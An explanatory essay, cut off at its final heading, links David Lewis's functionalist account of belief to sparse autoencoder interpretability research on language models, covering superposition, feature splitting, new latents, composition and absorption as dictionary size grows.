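# Feature splitting in sparse autoencoders and the question of which feature is the belief

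## Belief roles, features and the question of which feature fits

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train to break the internal activity of a larger network, usually a language model, into parts that a person can name. Each part is an entry in a learned dictionary. One entry may respond to text about dogs, another to legal language. Researchers choose how many entries the dictionary has, and a larger dictionary may show feature splitting, in which several specific entries replace a smaller dictionary's general one, such as entries for labradors and poodles instead of a single entry for dogs.

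Feature splitting bears on an older question in the philosophy of mind about what makes something inside a system a belief. Functionalists answer that a belief is whatever has the right causes and effects. On that view, finding a language model's belief that Rex is a dog means finding the internal state with the causes and effects of that belief. SAE features are candidates, but two dictionaries can provide different candidates for the same network at the same moment.

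### Defining belief by what it does

The usual example of functionalism is pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) describes pain as the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce the belief that something is wrong with the body, the desire to be out of that state, anxiety, and wincing or moaning. Some kind of nerve activity may fit this description in people, but a creature in which something quite different fits it can also be in pain.

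This description relies on belief and desire, which need defining themselves. They can't be defined one at a time, because beliefs produce behaviour only together with desires and other beliefs. Behaviourists tried to define each mental word by behaviour alone, so that believing it will rain would be a tendency to take an umbrella. But a man who believes it will rain and enjoys singing in the rain leaves the umbrella at home.

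The philosopher David Lewis showed how to define them all together, using a device from Frank Ramsey. *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (Lewis, 1972) starts with a detective telling the guests in a country house that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr. Body. He says that X was once Body's partner, Y set a time bomb in the attic, X gave Z a lead pipe, and so on. The guests have never heard these names, but they can follow because the story defines them. X is whoever did the things that X does in the story. Suppose the guests then learn that the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, and of no other three people. They must conclude that X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard. For Lewis, they deduce this conclusion and don't need to posit it to make their theory simpler.

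He expected brain science to identify mental states in the same way. By definition, a given mental state is the occupant of a certain causal role. If physiologists discover that a certain neural state occupies that role, then the mental state is that neural state.

The "story" in this case is common-sense psychology. Lewis would collect the platitudes that everyone knows, and knows everyone else to know, about how mental states, sensory stimuli and bodily movements cause one another, and join them into one long sentence. A toy version needs only three clauses:

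1. Evidence that p tends to cause a subject to believe that p.
2. Believing that p tends to cause a subject to believe what plainly follows from p.
3. Believing that doing A would bring about q, together with desiring q, tends to cause a subject to do A.

Write this sentence as T(belief, desire). Now cross out the two mental words and put variables in their place, which gives T(x, y): evidence that p tends to cause a subject to bear x to p, bearing x to p tends to cause the subject to bear x to what plainly follows from p, and so on. Put "there are an x and a y such that" in front, and the result is the Ramsey sentence of the theory:

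∃x ∃y T(x, y)

It contains no mental words, provided that "evidence" stands for something like sights and sounds (or, for a language model, text in its input). The definition then reads off the two terms in one go:

⟨belief, desire⟩ = the pair ⟨x, y⟩ such that T(x, y)

The procedure can handle the case of the man with no umbrella because clause 3 mentions both unknowns. It defines them together, as the pair of things that jointly produce behaviour, rather than defining either through behaviour alone. The word "the" in the definition presupposes that only one pair fits, and Lewis had separate rules for theories that several things satisfy equally well.

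The variable x stands for a relation. There are as many possible beliefs as there are propositions, and Lewis preferred to treat belief as one state that relates people to propositions, much as temperature relates objects to numbers. Fixing p gives the role of a particular belief. If p is "Rex is a dog", the toy theory describes a state that tends to be caused by evidence that Rex is a dog, tends to lead to the belief that Rex is an animal, and combines with desires to produce suitable action, such as buying him dog food. That pattern of causes and effects is the *belief role*. Whatever internal state plays the role in a given system is its *occupant* (philosophers also say "realizer").

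Because some of the platitudes may be false, Lewis let the theory be a long disjunction of all the ways in which most of them could be true together. If "most" means two of the three clauses, the toy theory becomes "1 and 2, or 1 and 3, or 2 and 3". A state that meets most of the requirements but not all is a *near-occupant*, and real candidates will usually be near-occupants. A theory with only three clauses is weak, and critics of functionalism have long worried that a theory made only of platitudes might be true of systems with no mind. The philosopher Ned Block's example is the economy of Bolivia. In an earlier paper, *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970), Lewis observed that a stronger theory is less likely to fit several things but more likely to fit nothing.

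Functionalists disagree about whether "belief" names the state that occupies the belief role or the higher-level property of having some state that occupies it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the two camps realizer functionalists and role functionalists, and counts Lewis's early work in the realizer camp. For a realizer functionalist, asking which feature is the belief means asking what the belief is. A role functionalist would put the question differently but cannot ignore it, because a system still has the belief only if something in it plays the role.

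### Activation vectors and superposition

In a language model, the natural place to look for something that plays the belief role is the *activations*, the numbers that the network computes afresh for each piece of text. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) propose this in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* and distinguish the activations from the weights, which store what the network has learned and stay the same from one text to the next. They argue that activations meet the main philosophical conditions for representing the world, but they leave open whether language models also have the stable dispositions to act that belief and desire require. The question of which feature is the belief therefore arises only if something in the model plays the belief role.

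Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. This first list for "cat" is the same in every sentence. The network then passes the lists through many layers, and each layer updates a token's list with information from the tokens before it. The list for "cat" may come to reflect that the cat is the subject of the sentence and is asleep. The network uses the last list to compute a probability for every possible next token. An *activation vector* is the list that one layer produces for one token.

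Some entries of such a vector, called neurons, each stand for one property of the text, but many respond to several unrelated properties. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In an image classifier, a single neuron responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. They are poor candidates for occupying a belief role, because no platitude about belief fits a state that Korean text and academic citations cause equally well.

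A leading explanation is *superposition*: the network represents more features than it has dimensions, by giving them overlapping directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, also from Anthropic, set out the idea and showed that it occurs in small artificial networks. A direction here is a fixed pattern across all the neurons of a layer. If feature 1 has direction w₁ and strength f₁, feature 2 has direction w₂ and strength f₂, and so on, then the activation vector is the sum

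h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

The dot product of h with a feature's direction gives a reading of how strongly that feature is present. The reading is exact when all the directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. But an n-dimensional space has room for only n such directions. With more than n features, some directions must overlap, and a feature that is present also shows up faintly in the readings for others, which is called interference.

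A case that Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use in their survey of the subject is small enough to do by hand. Take a plane, which has two dimensions, and place three directions of length 1 in it at 120 degrees to one another, like the spokes of a three-spoked wheel. The dot product of any two of them is −0.5. Suppose features can be absent (0) or present to a positive degree, and let the decoder apply a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers by zero and leaves the others alone. With each active feature at strength 1, the readings come out like this:

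| Active features | Readings for features 1, 2 and 3 | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is active, it produces a reading of −0.5 along each of the other two directions. The ReLU sets these readings to zero, so all three features are recovered exactly from two dimensions. When two features are active together, each lowers the other's reading from 1 to 0.5, which the ReLU cannot correct. A decoder designed for at most two active features could solve for both strengths and recover the correct value of 1 for each. When all three are active at equal strength, their directions cancel and the vector is zero, so no decoder can distinguish this input from one with no active features.

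How well the arrangement works depends on how rare the features are. If each is active on one input in a hundred, independently of the others, two or more coincide on about three inputs in ten thousand, so the simple decoder goes wrong on roughly 1% of the inputs where anything is active. If each is active half of the time, it goes wrong on half of all inputs. Elhage and colleagues found that trained networks also represented more features when the features were rarer. They trained small networks to compress artificial data with five features of unequal importance into two dimensions, then reconstruct the original values through a ReLU. When the features were nearly always active, the networks gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the networks represented four, in pairs that pointed in opposite directions.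 At 90%, they represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. Networks without the ReLU never represented more than one feature per dimension.

The number of directions that are *almost* at right angles to each other grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so large spaces have far more room for such directions than a plane does. This makes superposition plausible for language models, though Elhage and colleagues cautioned that it is very unclear how much of their toy results carries over. Polysemantic neurons alone do not prove superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that if two features each lie on their own neuron, rotating both by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features, even though the feature directions are still at right angles and do not overlap.

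The word "feature" is hard to define. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, but then an arbitrary mixture of cat and car is as much a feature as cat is. The second counts only properties that people understand, which excludes anything useful that a network has learned and people have not. The third, which they used, counts a property as a feature if a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to it. They admitted that this is slightly circular. None of the three helps much with *grain*, or how broad or narrow a feature should be. People understand "dog" and "labrador" equally well, and a large enough network might devote a neuron to either or both.

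### What a sparse autoencoder does

In the toy examples someone knows the directions in advance. In a trained language model nobody does, and SAEs are the most popular method of estimating them. The standard design, in the form that Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give, has two halves. An encoder takes an activation vector x with n entries, multiplies it by a matrix E, adds a vector of constants a, and applies a function σ such as the ReLU:

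f(x) = σ(Ex + a)

The result f(x) is a list with m entries, where m is usually much larger than n. Each entry is the activation of one *latent*. A decoder then tries to rebuild the original vector:

x̂ = Df(x) + b = f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + fₘ(x)dₘ + b

Here d₁, d₂ and so on are the columns of the matrix D, and each is the direction of one latent. The formula has the same form as the sum for superposition above, with latents in place of features. Whether the latents *are* the network's features is disputed, so this section uses "latent" for an entry in the autoencoder's dictionary and "feature" for something the network itself represents.

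Training adjusts E, D, a and b over a very large number of activation vectors so as to make the following loss small:

L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f(x))

Its left-hand part is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. S is a penalty that grows when many latents are active. Bricken and colleagues used the sum of all the activations, known as the L1 penalty. The number λ sets the exchange rate between the two: a higher λ buys fewer active latents at the price of a worse reconstruction. (Some designs add a further term, for instance to revive latents that have stopped firing.)

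The L1 penalty is needed because reconstruction alone doesn't determine the feature strengths. In the plane with three spokes, the directions add up to zero, so strengths of 1, 0 and 0 produce the same vector as 2, 1 and 1 or 3, 2 and 2, all with zero reconstruction error. The penalty selects the set with the smallest sum, which is 1, 0 and 0. This is correct if few features are active at a time, but if all three were active at equal strength, the SAE would assign each a strength of zero. An SAE's dictionary can therefore be no better than this assumption about how the network stores things.

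The number of latents, m, is the *dictionary size*. Researchers choose it before training, and the loss doesn't determine what it should be. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons in a one-layer language model. Leask and colleagues used dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents on GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. After training, people or other language models look at the texts on which a latent fires and summarise what they see in a label such as "dog", which plays no part in the training.

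To a functionalist, a belief role consists of causes and effects, but the loss depends only on the activation vector and not on what later layers do with it. Bricken and colleagues saw this as an advantage because the effects can then serve as an independent check. They wanted to interpret both when a latent is active and what changing it does, and they wanted the two interpretations to agree. Under the toy theory, a belief has to meet a similar condition.

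Researchers check the effects by intervening. To *ablate* a latent is to take its contribution out of the activation vector:

x′ = x − fᵢ(x)dᵢ

The network then carries on from x′ instead of x, and the experimenter watches how the output changes. To *steer* with a latent is to push the vector along its direction, for example by holding the latent at a chosen value c:

x′ = x + (c − fᵢ(x))dᵢ

Setting c to 0 is the same as ablation, and setting it high shows what the network does when the latent is much more active than the text warrants. The philosophical paper *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) describes this method under its common name, "clamping". One can also feed the edited reconstruction to the later layers in place of x, but this removes whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, which can also change the output.

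Interventions matter because a network may not use a property that an observer can read from its activations. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss a network that learned the board game Othello only from lists of moves. Researchers trained a separate classifier, called a probe, to predict from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty, and it was wrong only 1.7% of the time. But a powerful enough probe might have recovered the list of moves from the activations and computed the board from that. Researchers can test whether the network itself uses the state of the board by editing the activations to change a square's colour and checking whether the network's choice of moves changes to match.

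When directions overlap, however, an ablation is less clean than it looks. In the plane example, suppose features 1 and 2 are both active at strength 1, so each has a reading of 0.5. Ablating feature 1 by its measured value subtracts half of its direction. Its reading falls to 0, but half of it is still in the vector, and the reading for feature 2 rises from 0.5 to 0.75. An experimenter who saw the output change could not be sure which of these changes was responsible. Shi and colleagues therefore put a successful ablation or steering experiment near the top of their scale of claims about a feature. They reserve the very top for an account that correctly predicts what the network would do in cases the account was not fitted to.

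### Rex and the two dictionaries

In an invented example, a language model has processed the sentence "Rex is a labrador", and a later token refers to Rex. Researchers have trained two SAEs on a middle layer of the model, one with a small dictionary and one with a large dictionary, and they take the activation vector for that token at the same layer. The small dictionary has a latent that they have labelled "dog". The large dictionary has no such latent, but it has three that they have labelled "labrador", "poodle" and "other dogs". On the token for Rex, "dog" fires in the small dictionary, and of the three latents in the large dictionary, only "labrador" fires.

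(A latent labelled "dog" is not yet a belief that *Rex* is a dog. The example takes it for granted that when the latent fires on a token that refers to Rex, the network is representing Rex as a dog. How networks tie properties to individuals is a question in its own right, and it would arise for every candidate below alike.)

Both dictionaries can be working properly, as an example with made-up numbers illustrates. Let u be a direction for what all dogs have in common and v a direction, at right angles to u, for what is specific to labradors, each of length 1. Let the activation vector for Rex be u + 0.5v, and let the L1 penalty have λ = 0.1. The small dictionary has no room for a latent per breed. Its "dog" latent points along u and fires at strength 1, which leaves 0.5v unexplained. The error is 0.25 and the penalty 0.1, so the loss is 0.35. The large dictionary's "labrador" latent points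 along u + 0.5v and fires at about 1.12, so the error is zero and the loss is about 0.11. The large dictionary could instead have kept a general "dog" latent along u and added one along v for the breed. That pair also reconstructs the vector perfectly, but its strengths add up to 1.5, so the loss is 0.15. For the vector for Rex, the L1 penalty will favour the single "labrador" latent over the pair whatever the numbers, because the diagonal of a rectangle is shorter than two adjacent sides combined.

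If p is "Rex is a dog", clause 1 of the toy theory requires a state that tends to be caused by evidence that Rex is a dog. The "dog" and "labrador" features both meet this requirement on the sentence the model actually processed. But if the text had called Rex a poodle, "dog" would still have fired and "labrador" would not. A defender of the large dictionary can reply that the candidate should be the trio, meaning that at least one of "labrador", "poodle" and "other dogs" is active, and the trio fires in exactly the cases in which "dog" does.

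Clause 2 requires effects on further beliefs, such as the belief that Rex is an animal. If the later layers compute this belief from the u part of the vector alone, ablating "dog" and ablating "labrador" damage it equally. The first subtracts u, and the second subtracts u + 0.5v, which also removes all of u. The two ablations also have the same effect on anything the model does because Rex is a dog. This covers clause 3, if we suppose that the model has something like desires, such as a standing aim to recommend suitable pet food. The ablations differ only in their effect on conclusions that depend on the breed, which are lost when "labrador" is ablated but not when "dog" is.

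So "dog" has a point in its favour, since it fires on all the right occasions and removing it damages nothing else. But the model can presumably also say what breed Rex is, and common sense would credit it with the belief that Rex is a labrador as readily as with the belief that he is a dog. The small dictionary has no candidate for the labrador belief, because the information is in the 0.5v that it failed to rebuild. The large dictionary has an excellent candidate for "Rex is a labrador", but a candidate for "Rex is a dog" has to be assembled from several latents. "Labrador" cannot fill both roles on a strict reading of clause 2, under which believing that Rex is a labrador tends to *cause* the belief that he is a dog, because the latent would then have to cause its own firing.

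Lewis allowed one role to have different occupants in different organisms, or even in different people. Rex's case is stranger because the network, the sentence and the activation vector all stay the same when researchers switch from the small dictionary to the large one. Either one of the candidates occupies the role of believing that Rex is a dog, and some of the dictionaries have missed it, or the role has an occupant only relative to a dictionary. If the occupant is relative, asking for the belief without specifying a dictionary is like asking for a train's speed without specifying a frame of reference.

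Much depends on what latents are. Bricken and colleagues asked whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features, or whether features are only a convenient description after the fact. They were agnostic, but thought that finding similar features in different models was some evidence for the first view. That view would require what Leask and colleagues call *canonical units*, which are unique, complete and impossible to divide into smaller parts. A network that had them would have a definite set of candidates for the belief before anyone trained a dictionary on it. Leask and colleagues argue that SAEs do not find such units, and say they do not know whether any exist.

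## What happens to features as the dictionary grows

It is hard to test directly whether a network has canonical units, but researchers can observe what changes when they train a larger dictionary on the same layer of the same network. Splitting is only one of the changes. A latent may appear for something that the smaller dictionary left out altogether. Two broad latents may give way to one that stands for their combination, which Leask and colleagues call composition. Or a broad latent may survive but stop firing on some of the cases that its label covers, which is *absorption*. The latents in this table are invented:

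| Change | Smaller dictionary | Larger dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting | "dog" | "labrador", "poodle" and "other dogs" |
| New latent | nothing for veterinary drugs | "veterinary drugs" |
| Composition | "dog" and "asleep" | "sleeping dog" |
| Absorption | "dog", which fires on every dog | "labrador", and a "dog" latent that fires on every dog except labradors |

### Splitting

Bricken and colleagues named feature splitting, and one of their main examples is base64, a way of writing any file as a string made up mostly of letters and digits. Their dictionary of 512 latents had one latent for base64, which seemed to fire on every token of such a string. The dictionary of 4,096 had three, and the dictionary of 16,384 had many more. One of the three fired mainly on letters and another mainly on digits. The third responded to base64 strings that encode plain text. It had looked arbitrary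 until the researchers noticed that it responded strongly to a token that decodes to six spaces. Together, the three seemed to cover the same tokens as the single latent in the smallest dictionary.

For the belief role, it matters whether the narrower latents also have different effects. The letter latent and the digit latent raise the probability of largely the same next tokens, but the digit latent raises the probability of another digit much less. Bricken and colleagues attribute this to the tokenizer, which joins neighbouring digits into one token, so a token made of digits is never followed by another. The network had learned this regularity, but it was not visible in the single base64 latent.

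The effects also became narrower in mathematical text. The smallest dictionary had a latent that fired on "the" in mathematical prose and made words like "denominator", "remainder" and "theorem" more likely to come next. The dictionary of 16,384 latents had separate ones for separate fields. One for machine learning made "dataset" and "classifier" more likely, and one for abstract algebra did the same for "quotient" and "subgroup". But Bricken and colleagues found that latents could merge as well as split from one dictionary size to the next, so a narrow latent may come from two broad ones. This complicates the suggestion that a broad belief corresponds to a group of narrow latents, because the groups for different beliefs can overlap.

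Some narrowing follows arithmetically from adding latents while the number active on each token stays about the same. Leask and colleagues trained eight dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2 Small, each twice the size of the one before. The average number of latents active on a token rose only from about 35 in the dictionary of 768 latents to about 44 in the dictionary of 98,304. The average latent therefore fires on 4.6% of tokens in the smallest dictionary and on 0.045% in the largest, about a hundred times less often. A latent in a larger dictionary may be rare because it covers part of what a latent in a smaller dictionary covered, or because it covers something rare that no latent in the smaller dictionary did.

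### New latents

The best-known evidence for entirely new latents comes from a much larger network, Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model at the time. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three dictionaries on its middle layer, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. Leask and colleagues report that a larger dictionary had latents for particular chemical elements that a smaller one did not represent.

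The number of working latents grew less than these sizes suggest. Templeton and colleagues called a latent dead if it never fired on a sample of ten million tokens. By this test, about 2% of the smallest dictionary was dead, 35% of the middle one and 65% of the largest. That leaves roughly 1.0, 2.7 and 11.7 million working latents, so the largest dictionary had about 11 times as many as the smallest, rather than 32 times.

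It is hard to tell from labels alone what happens to a smaller dictionary's latents in a larger one. An online commentary, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, searched the largest dictionary for counterparts to 22 safety-related latents from the smallest and found loose matches for seven. One match pairs a latent for making weapons or drugs with one for making drugs, which looks like splitting. Another pairs villainous plots to take over the world with expressions of a desire to seize power, which is if anything broader. Because the commentary compared descriptions by eye, it can't show whether the other fifteen latents split, disappeared or merely acquired different descriptions.

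Leask and colleagues developed a more systematic method called stitching. A researcher takes a latent from a larger dictionary and adds its contribution to a smaller dictionary's reconstruction. If the reconstruction improves, the latent carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked, and they call it a *novel latent*. If the reconstruction gets worse, the smaller dictionary had already captured much of the same information, which is now counted twice, and they call the latent a *reconstruction latent*.

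In the made-up example, Rex's vector is u + 0.5v. The small dictionary's "dog" latent contributed u to its reconstruction, leaving an error of 0.25. Adding the large dictionary's "labrador" latent, which contributes u + 0.5v, brings the reconstruction to 2u + 0.5v and raises the error to 1, so "labrador" counts as a reconstruction latent. But if "labrador" replaces "dog" instead of being added to it, the error falls to zero. A reconstruction latent can therefore also carry new information, mixed with information the small dictionary already captured.

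Testing every combination of latents would take far too much computing, so Leask and colleagues used a shortcut based on *cosine similarity*, the dot product of two directions after both have been scaled to length 1. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For each latent in the larger dictionary, they found its highest similarity to any latent in the smaller one. In the GPT-2 dictionaries, they classed a latent as novel if that similarity was below 0.7. ("Labrador" and "dog" in the example have a similarity of 0.89.) They also compared two public dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 2B, a model with about two billion parameters. These had 16,384 and 32,768 latents, and the best threshold for them was 0.4. They chose both thresholds after looking at how adding individual latents affected the error, so the line between old and new latents is a practical one that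 differs between models.

In a comparison of the two smallest GPT-2 dictionaries, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the larger one (43%) counted as novel. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure", and its closest matches in the 768-latent dictionary have a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. The smaller dictionary's error is 0.59 higher on inputs where this latent fires than on other inputs, while the larger dictionary's is only 0.29 higher. The novelty is unlikely to be an accident of training, because about 94% of latents had a close match when two dictionaries of the same size were compared.

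Adding all the novel latents to the dictionary of 768 reduced its error by almost 10%, roughly half of the 18% reduction from moving to the full dictionary of 1,536. Much of the rest presumably comes from replacing old latents with their closest counterparts. According to the paper's main text, these replacements improved reconstruction on average, but according to a caption in its appendix, they generally made it worse. For this pair of dictionaries, the total error reductions support the main text, as does the Rex example, in which replacing "dog" with "labrador" removes the error.

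A network may represent a property even if a small dictionary has no latent for it. Even the largest dictionary may miss some properties, since the error was still falling at the top of the range. It fell by about 6% when Leask and colleagues went from 49,152 latents to 98,304.

A larger dictionary may also use its extra latents in a less useful way. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, built a mathematical model of how an SAE divides its latents among the features in the data. Some of these features are manifolds, which take up several dimensions instead of lying along a single direction. The days of the week are a likely example, since in GPT-2 they seem to lie around a circle. An SAE can cover a circle with seven latents or with seven hundred. As the number grows, each latent covers a shorter arc and the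 reconstruction gets slightly better. In one regime of the model, a growing dictionary mostly adds latents for rarer features, while in another a great many latents go to a few manifolds. Splitting a manifold in this way need not have a natural stopping point, and a latent for a tiny arc would be a poor candidate for a belief in the ordinary sense.

Studies also disagree about whether larger dictionaries are better. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, a 2024 paper from OpenAI, describes a dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4. All of its measures of quality generally improved with dictionary size, including whether the dictionary recovered features the researchers expected to find, how well explanations fit the latents' activity, and how few downstream effects a latent had. Leask and colleagues found that when they used a single latent to detect something like the sentiment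 of an Amazon review, the best dictionary size depended on the dataset. They also tested whether ablating the latents for one concept left other concepts intact, and larger dictionaries tended to do worse, though not at every increase in size. This last test is the closest to what a belief role requires, because removing whatever occupies the role should damage the effects of that belief and spare those of other beliefs.

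### Composition

Some latents in Leask and colleagues' larger dictionaries were similar to several latents in a smaller one. To explain this, they imagine a network that represents three colours (red, green and blue) and three shapes (circle, square and triangle). A small dictionary can have six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, so a blue square activates two. A larger dictionary can have nine, one for each combination, so a blue square activates only the "blue square" latent. The training penalty on active latents favours the second arrangement, even though it adds no information. With ten colours and ten shapes, 100 combined latents would replace 20 simple ones.

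The large dictionary has lost both the "blue" and "square" latents, and "blue square" is part of the replacement for each. Someone interested only in colour could easily mistake this for splitting, because "blue circle", "blue square" and "blue triangle" together cover the same cases as "blue" did. In the small dictionary, a belief that the object is blue and a belief that it is square had separate candidates, but in the large one "blue square" is a candidate for part of both.

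In the small dictionary, an experimenter can ablate "blue" and see whether the network still treats the object as a square. In the larger dictionary, ablating "blue square" removes both properties, so the experiment can't show which one changed the output. If common sense treats the belief that the object is blue and the belief that it is square as distinct, with different typical effects, then the combined latent at best comes close to filling the role of either one.

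To test whether real latents are combinations of this kind, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, or *meta-SAE*, on the 49,152 latent directions of a GPT-2 dictionary instead of on activation vectors. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents of its own, called meta-latents, and used about four of them to approximate each original latent. It decomposed the latent for Albert Einstein into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German matters, electricity and words that start with a capital E.

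Leask and colleagues checked the decompositions with a matching test. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, read the descriptions of the meta-latents active for a given latent, then had to pick that latent's description from five. It was right for 73% of a sample of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also closely resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary of similar size. When the researchers replaced the meta-latents' directions with the most similar ones from the ordinary dictionary and retrained the encoder, reconstruction got only slightly worse. So the large dictionary's "Einstein" latent is at least partly a sum of things that have their own latents in a smaller dictionary.

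The qualification "in part" is needed because the meta-SAE accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions. The rest might be parts that it missed, or something specific to Einstein that can't be broken down. The parts it found are also not always what a person would call parts of the concept. The meta-SAE split the latent for the Android operating system into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. The cities presumably appear because technology companies have offices there, but believing that a phone runs Android does not involve any belief about Californian cities. The parts might well also change with the meta-SAE's own dictionary size and sparsity setting. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the large dictionary's latents can be divided than that these are the right parts.

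Leask and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only two language models and no dictionary as large as Templeton and colleagues'. Their reported meta-SAE results come only from GPT-2, which is old and small. They also say their methods do not identify the right dictionary size for a given task.

### Absorption

After a split, a researcher can see that "dog" is gone because only narrower labels remain. In absorption, the broad label is still there, and its latent fires on most of the cases it should. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) discovered absorption using a simple spelling task in *A is for Absorption*.

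A language model receives whole tokens rather than letters, so it can give the first letter of "dog" only if it has learned this about the token. The prompt gives a few examples, such as that "tartan" starts with T, and the model must then supply the first letter of "dog". Spelling is a useful test because anyone can check the answer for every word. For each letter, Chanin and colleagues trained a probe to recognise words that start with it from the activation vector of the word's token, then looked in each dictionary for the latent that best matched the probe. Most of the work used Gemma 2 2B and Google DeepMind's public dictionaries for it, which have about 16,000 and 65,000 latents.

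The first-letter latents did worse than the probes in every dictionary. In dictionaries with few active latents per token, they were usually right when they fired but missed many words. In dictionaries with many active latents per token, they missed fewer words but fired more often on words that start with a different letter.

Ordinary splitting explains some of the missed words. One dictionary had one latent for words starting with a capital L and another for words starting with a lowercase l, and the two together detected L-words much better than either did alone. Chanin and colleagues don't regard this as a problem, because both latents are easy to find and label.

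Other misses were stranger, such as one in a dictionary for layer 3. A latent there seemed to stand for "starts with S". Its F1 score, which combines how often a classifier is right when it fires with how many of the true cases it catches, was 0.81 out of 1. It fired on many S-words but not on "short", although the probe classified "short" as an S-word and the model could spell it. A latent that responds almost only to variants of "short" fired instead.

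Chanin and colleagues then compared the "short" latent's direction with the probe for S and found a cosine similarity of 0.12, about a fifth of the figure for the "starts with S" latent. But on "short" it fired about five times as strongly as the "starts with S" latent would on a typical S-word, so it added about as much of the S direction to the vector. Ablating it reduced the correct letter's lead over the average wrong letter by more than 6 logits (the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities). No other latent had an effect of even 0.5. To check whether the spelling depended on something else in the "short" latent, they removed the S direction from it and ablated what remained, which had almost no effect. The latent's component along the S direction was therefore supplying the first-letter information that the "starts with S" latent normally supplies.

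Suppose p is "this word starts with S". On most S-words, the "starts with S" latent has the right causes and effects, so it is a good candidate for the belief role. On "short" it is inactive, and a researcher watching only that latent would wrongly conclude that the network lacked the information. The "short" latent has the right effects on this one word, but it also carries whatever else the network represents about "short". Only the direction for S is present in both cases, and a different latent adds it to the rebuilt vector in each.

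The same problem can arise with the dictionaries for Rex. If researchers looked at only a few texts on which the large dictionary's "other dogs" latent fires, they might easily label it "dog". The latent would not fire on the token for Rex, so the network would seem not to represent him as a dog.

To find out how common this is, Chanin and colleagues used a procedure with three steps:

1. They find the latent, or the set of latents, that best recognises a given first letter, and add a further latent to the set only if it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. This keeps ordinary splits, such as capital and small L, from counting as absorption.
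2. They collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of these latents fires.
3. For each such word, they estimate how much ablating each latent would reduce the correct letter's lead. They count a case of absorption if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect is at least 1 logit larger than the runner-up's.

The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of words with that first letter that the probe classifies correctly. It was higher in wider dictionaries and in those with fewer active latents per token. It varied widely between letters and showed no obvious pattern across layers. Absorption appeared in every language-model dictionary tested, including hundreds of public ones. Training a bigger dictionary to find a clean "dog" latent is therefore likely to produce one that more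 often fails to activate when it should.

These rates are probably too low. The procedure misses cases in which several narrow latents jointly represent the broad feature, and cases of *partial* absorption, in which the broad latent still fires but only weakly. Chanin and colleagues produced partial absorption in small artificial experiments by letting the strength of the broad feature vary.

Common ways of checking a label would not reveal the problem. Researchers often look at the texts on which a latent fires most strongly and check whether the concept is present in them. A latent with holes passes this test because the holes are in texts on which it does not fire. *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports high scores of this kind for its examples, such as a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge, but adds that it was harder to measure how reliably a latent fires when its concept is present. The bridge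 latent fired strongly on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, which is some evidence that it fires reliably, but covers only a few texts.

Chanin and colleagues also tried to change the model's answers. They switched off the latent for a word's true first letter and set the latent for a randomly chosen letter to its usual strength. In the best dictionaries, at layers 7 to 9, this often made the model give the new letter. But the edit worked completely on some words and had no effect on others, which the average does not show. It also worked better with the dictionaries of 16,000 latents than with those of 65,000. First-letter latents can therefore cause the model's answers, but how well they do so can vary from word to word.

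The direct evidence for absorption comes from small models. Chanin and colleagues studied Gemma 2 2B and trained dictionaries on the first eight layers of Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. In Gemma, their procedure works only up to layer 17. By about layer 18, the network has copied the first letter from the word's own token to the position where it outputs its answer, so ablating a latent at the word's token has little effect. The researchers expect absorption to continue in later layers, but their test can't confirm it.

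Spelling is also a narrow test. Chanin and colleagues trace absorption to the sparsity penalty and expect it wherever one feature implies another. A labrador is always a dog, just as the word "short" always starts with S, but the first-letter task does not measure how often the "dog" latent in a real dictionary fails to fire on labradors.

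## The view that the network has one true set of features

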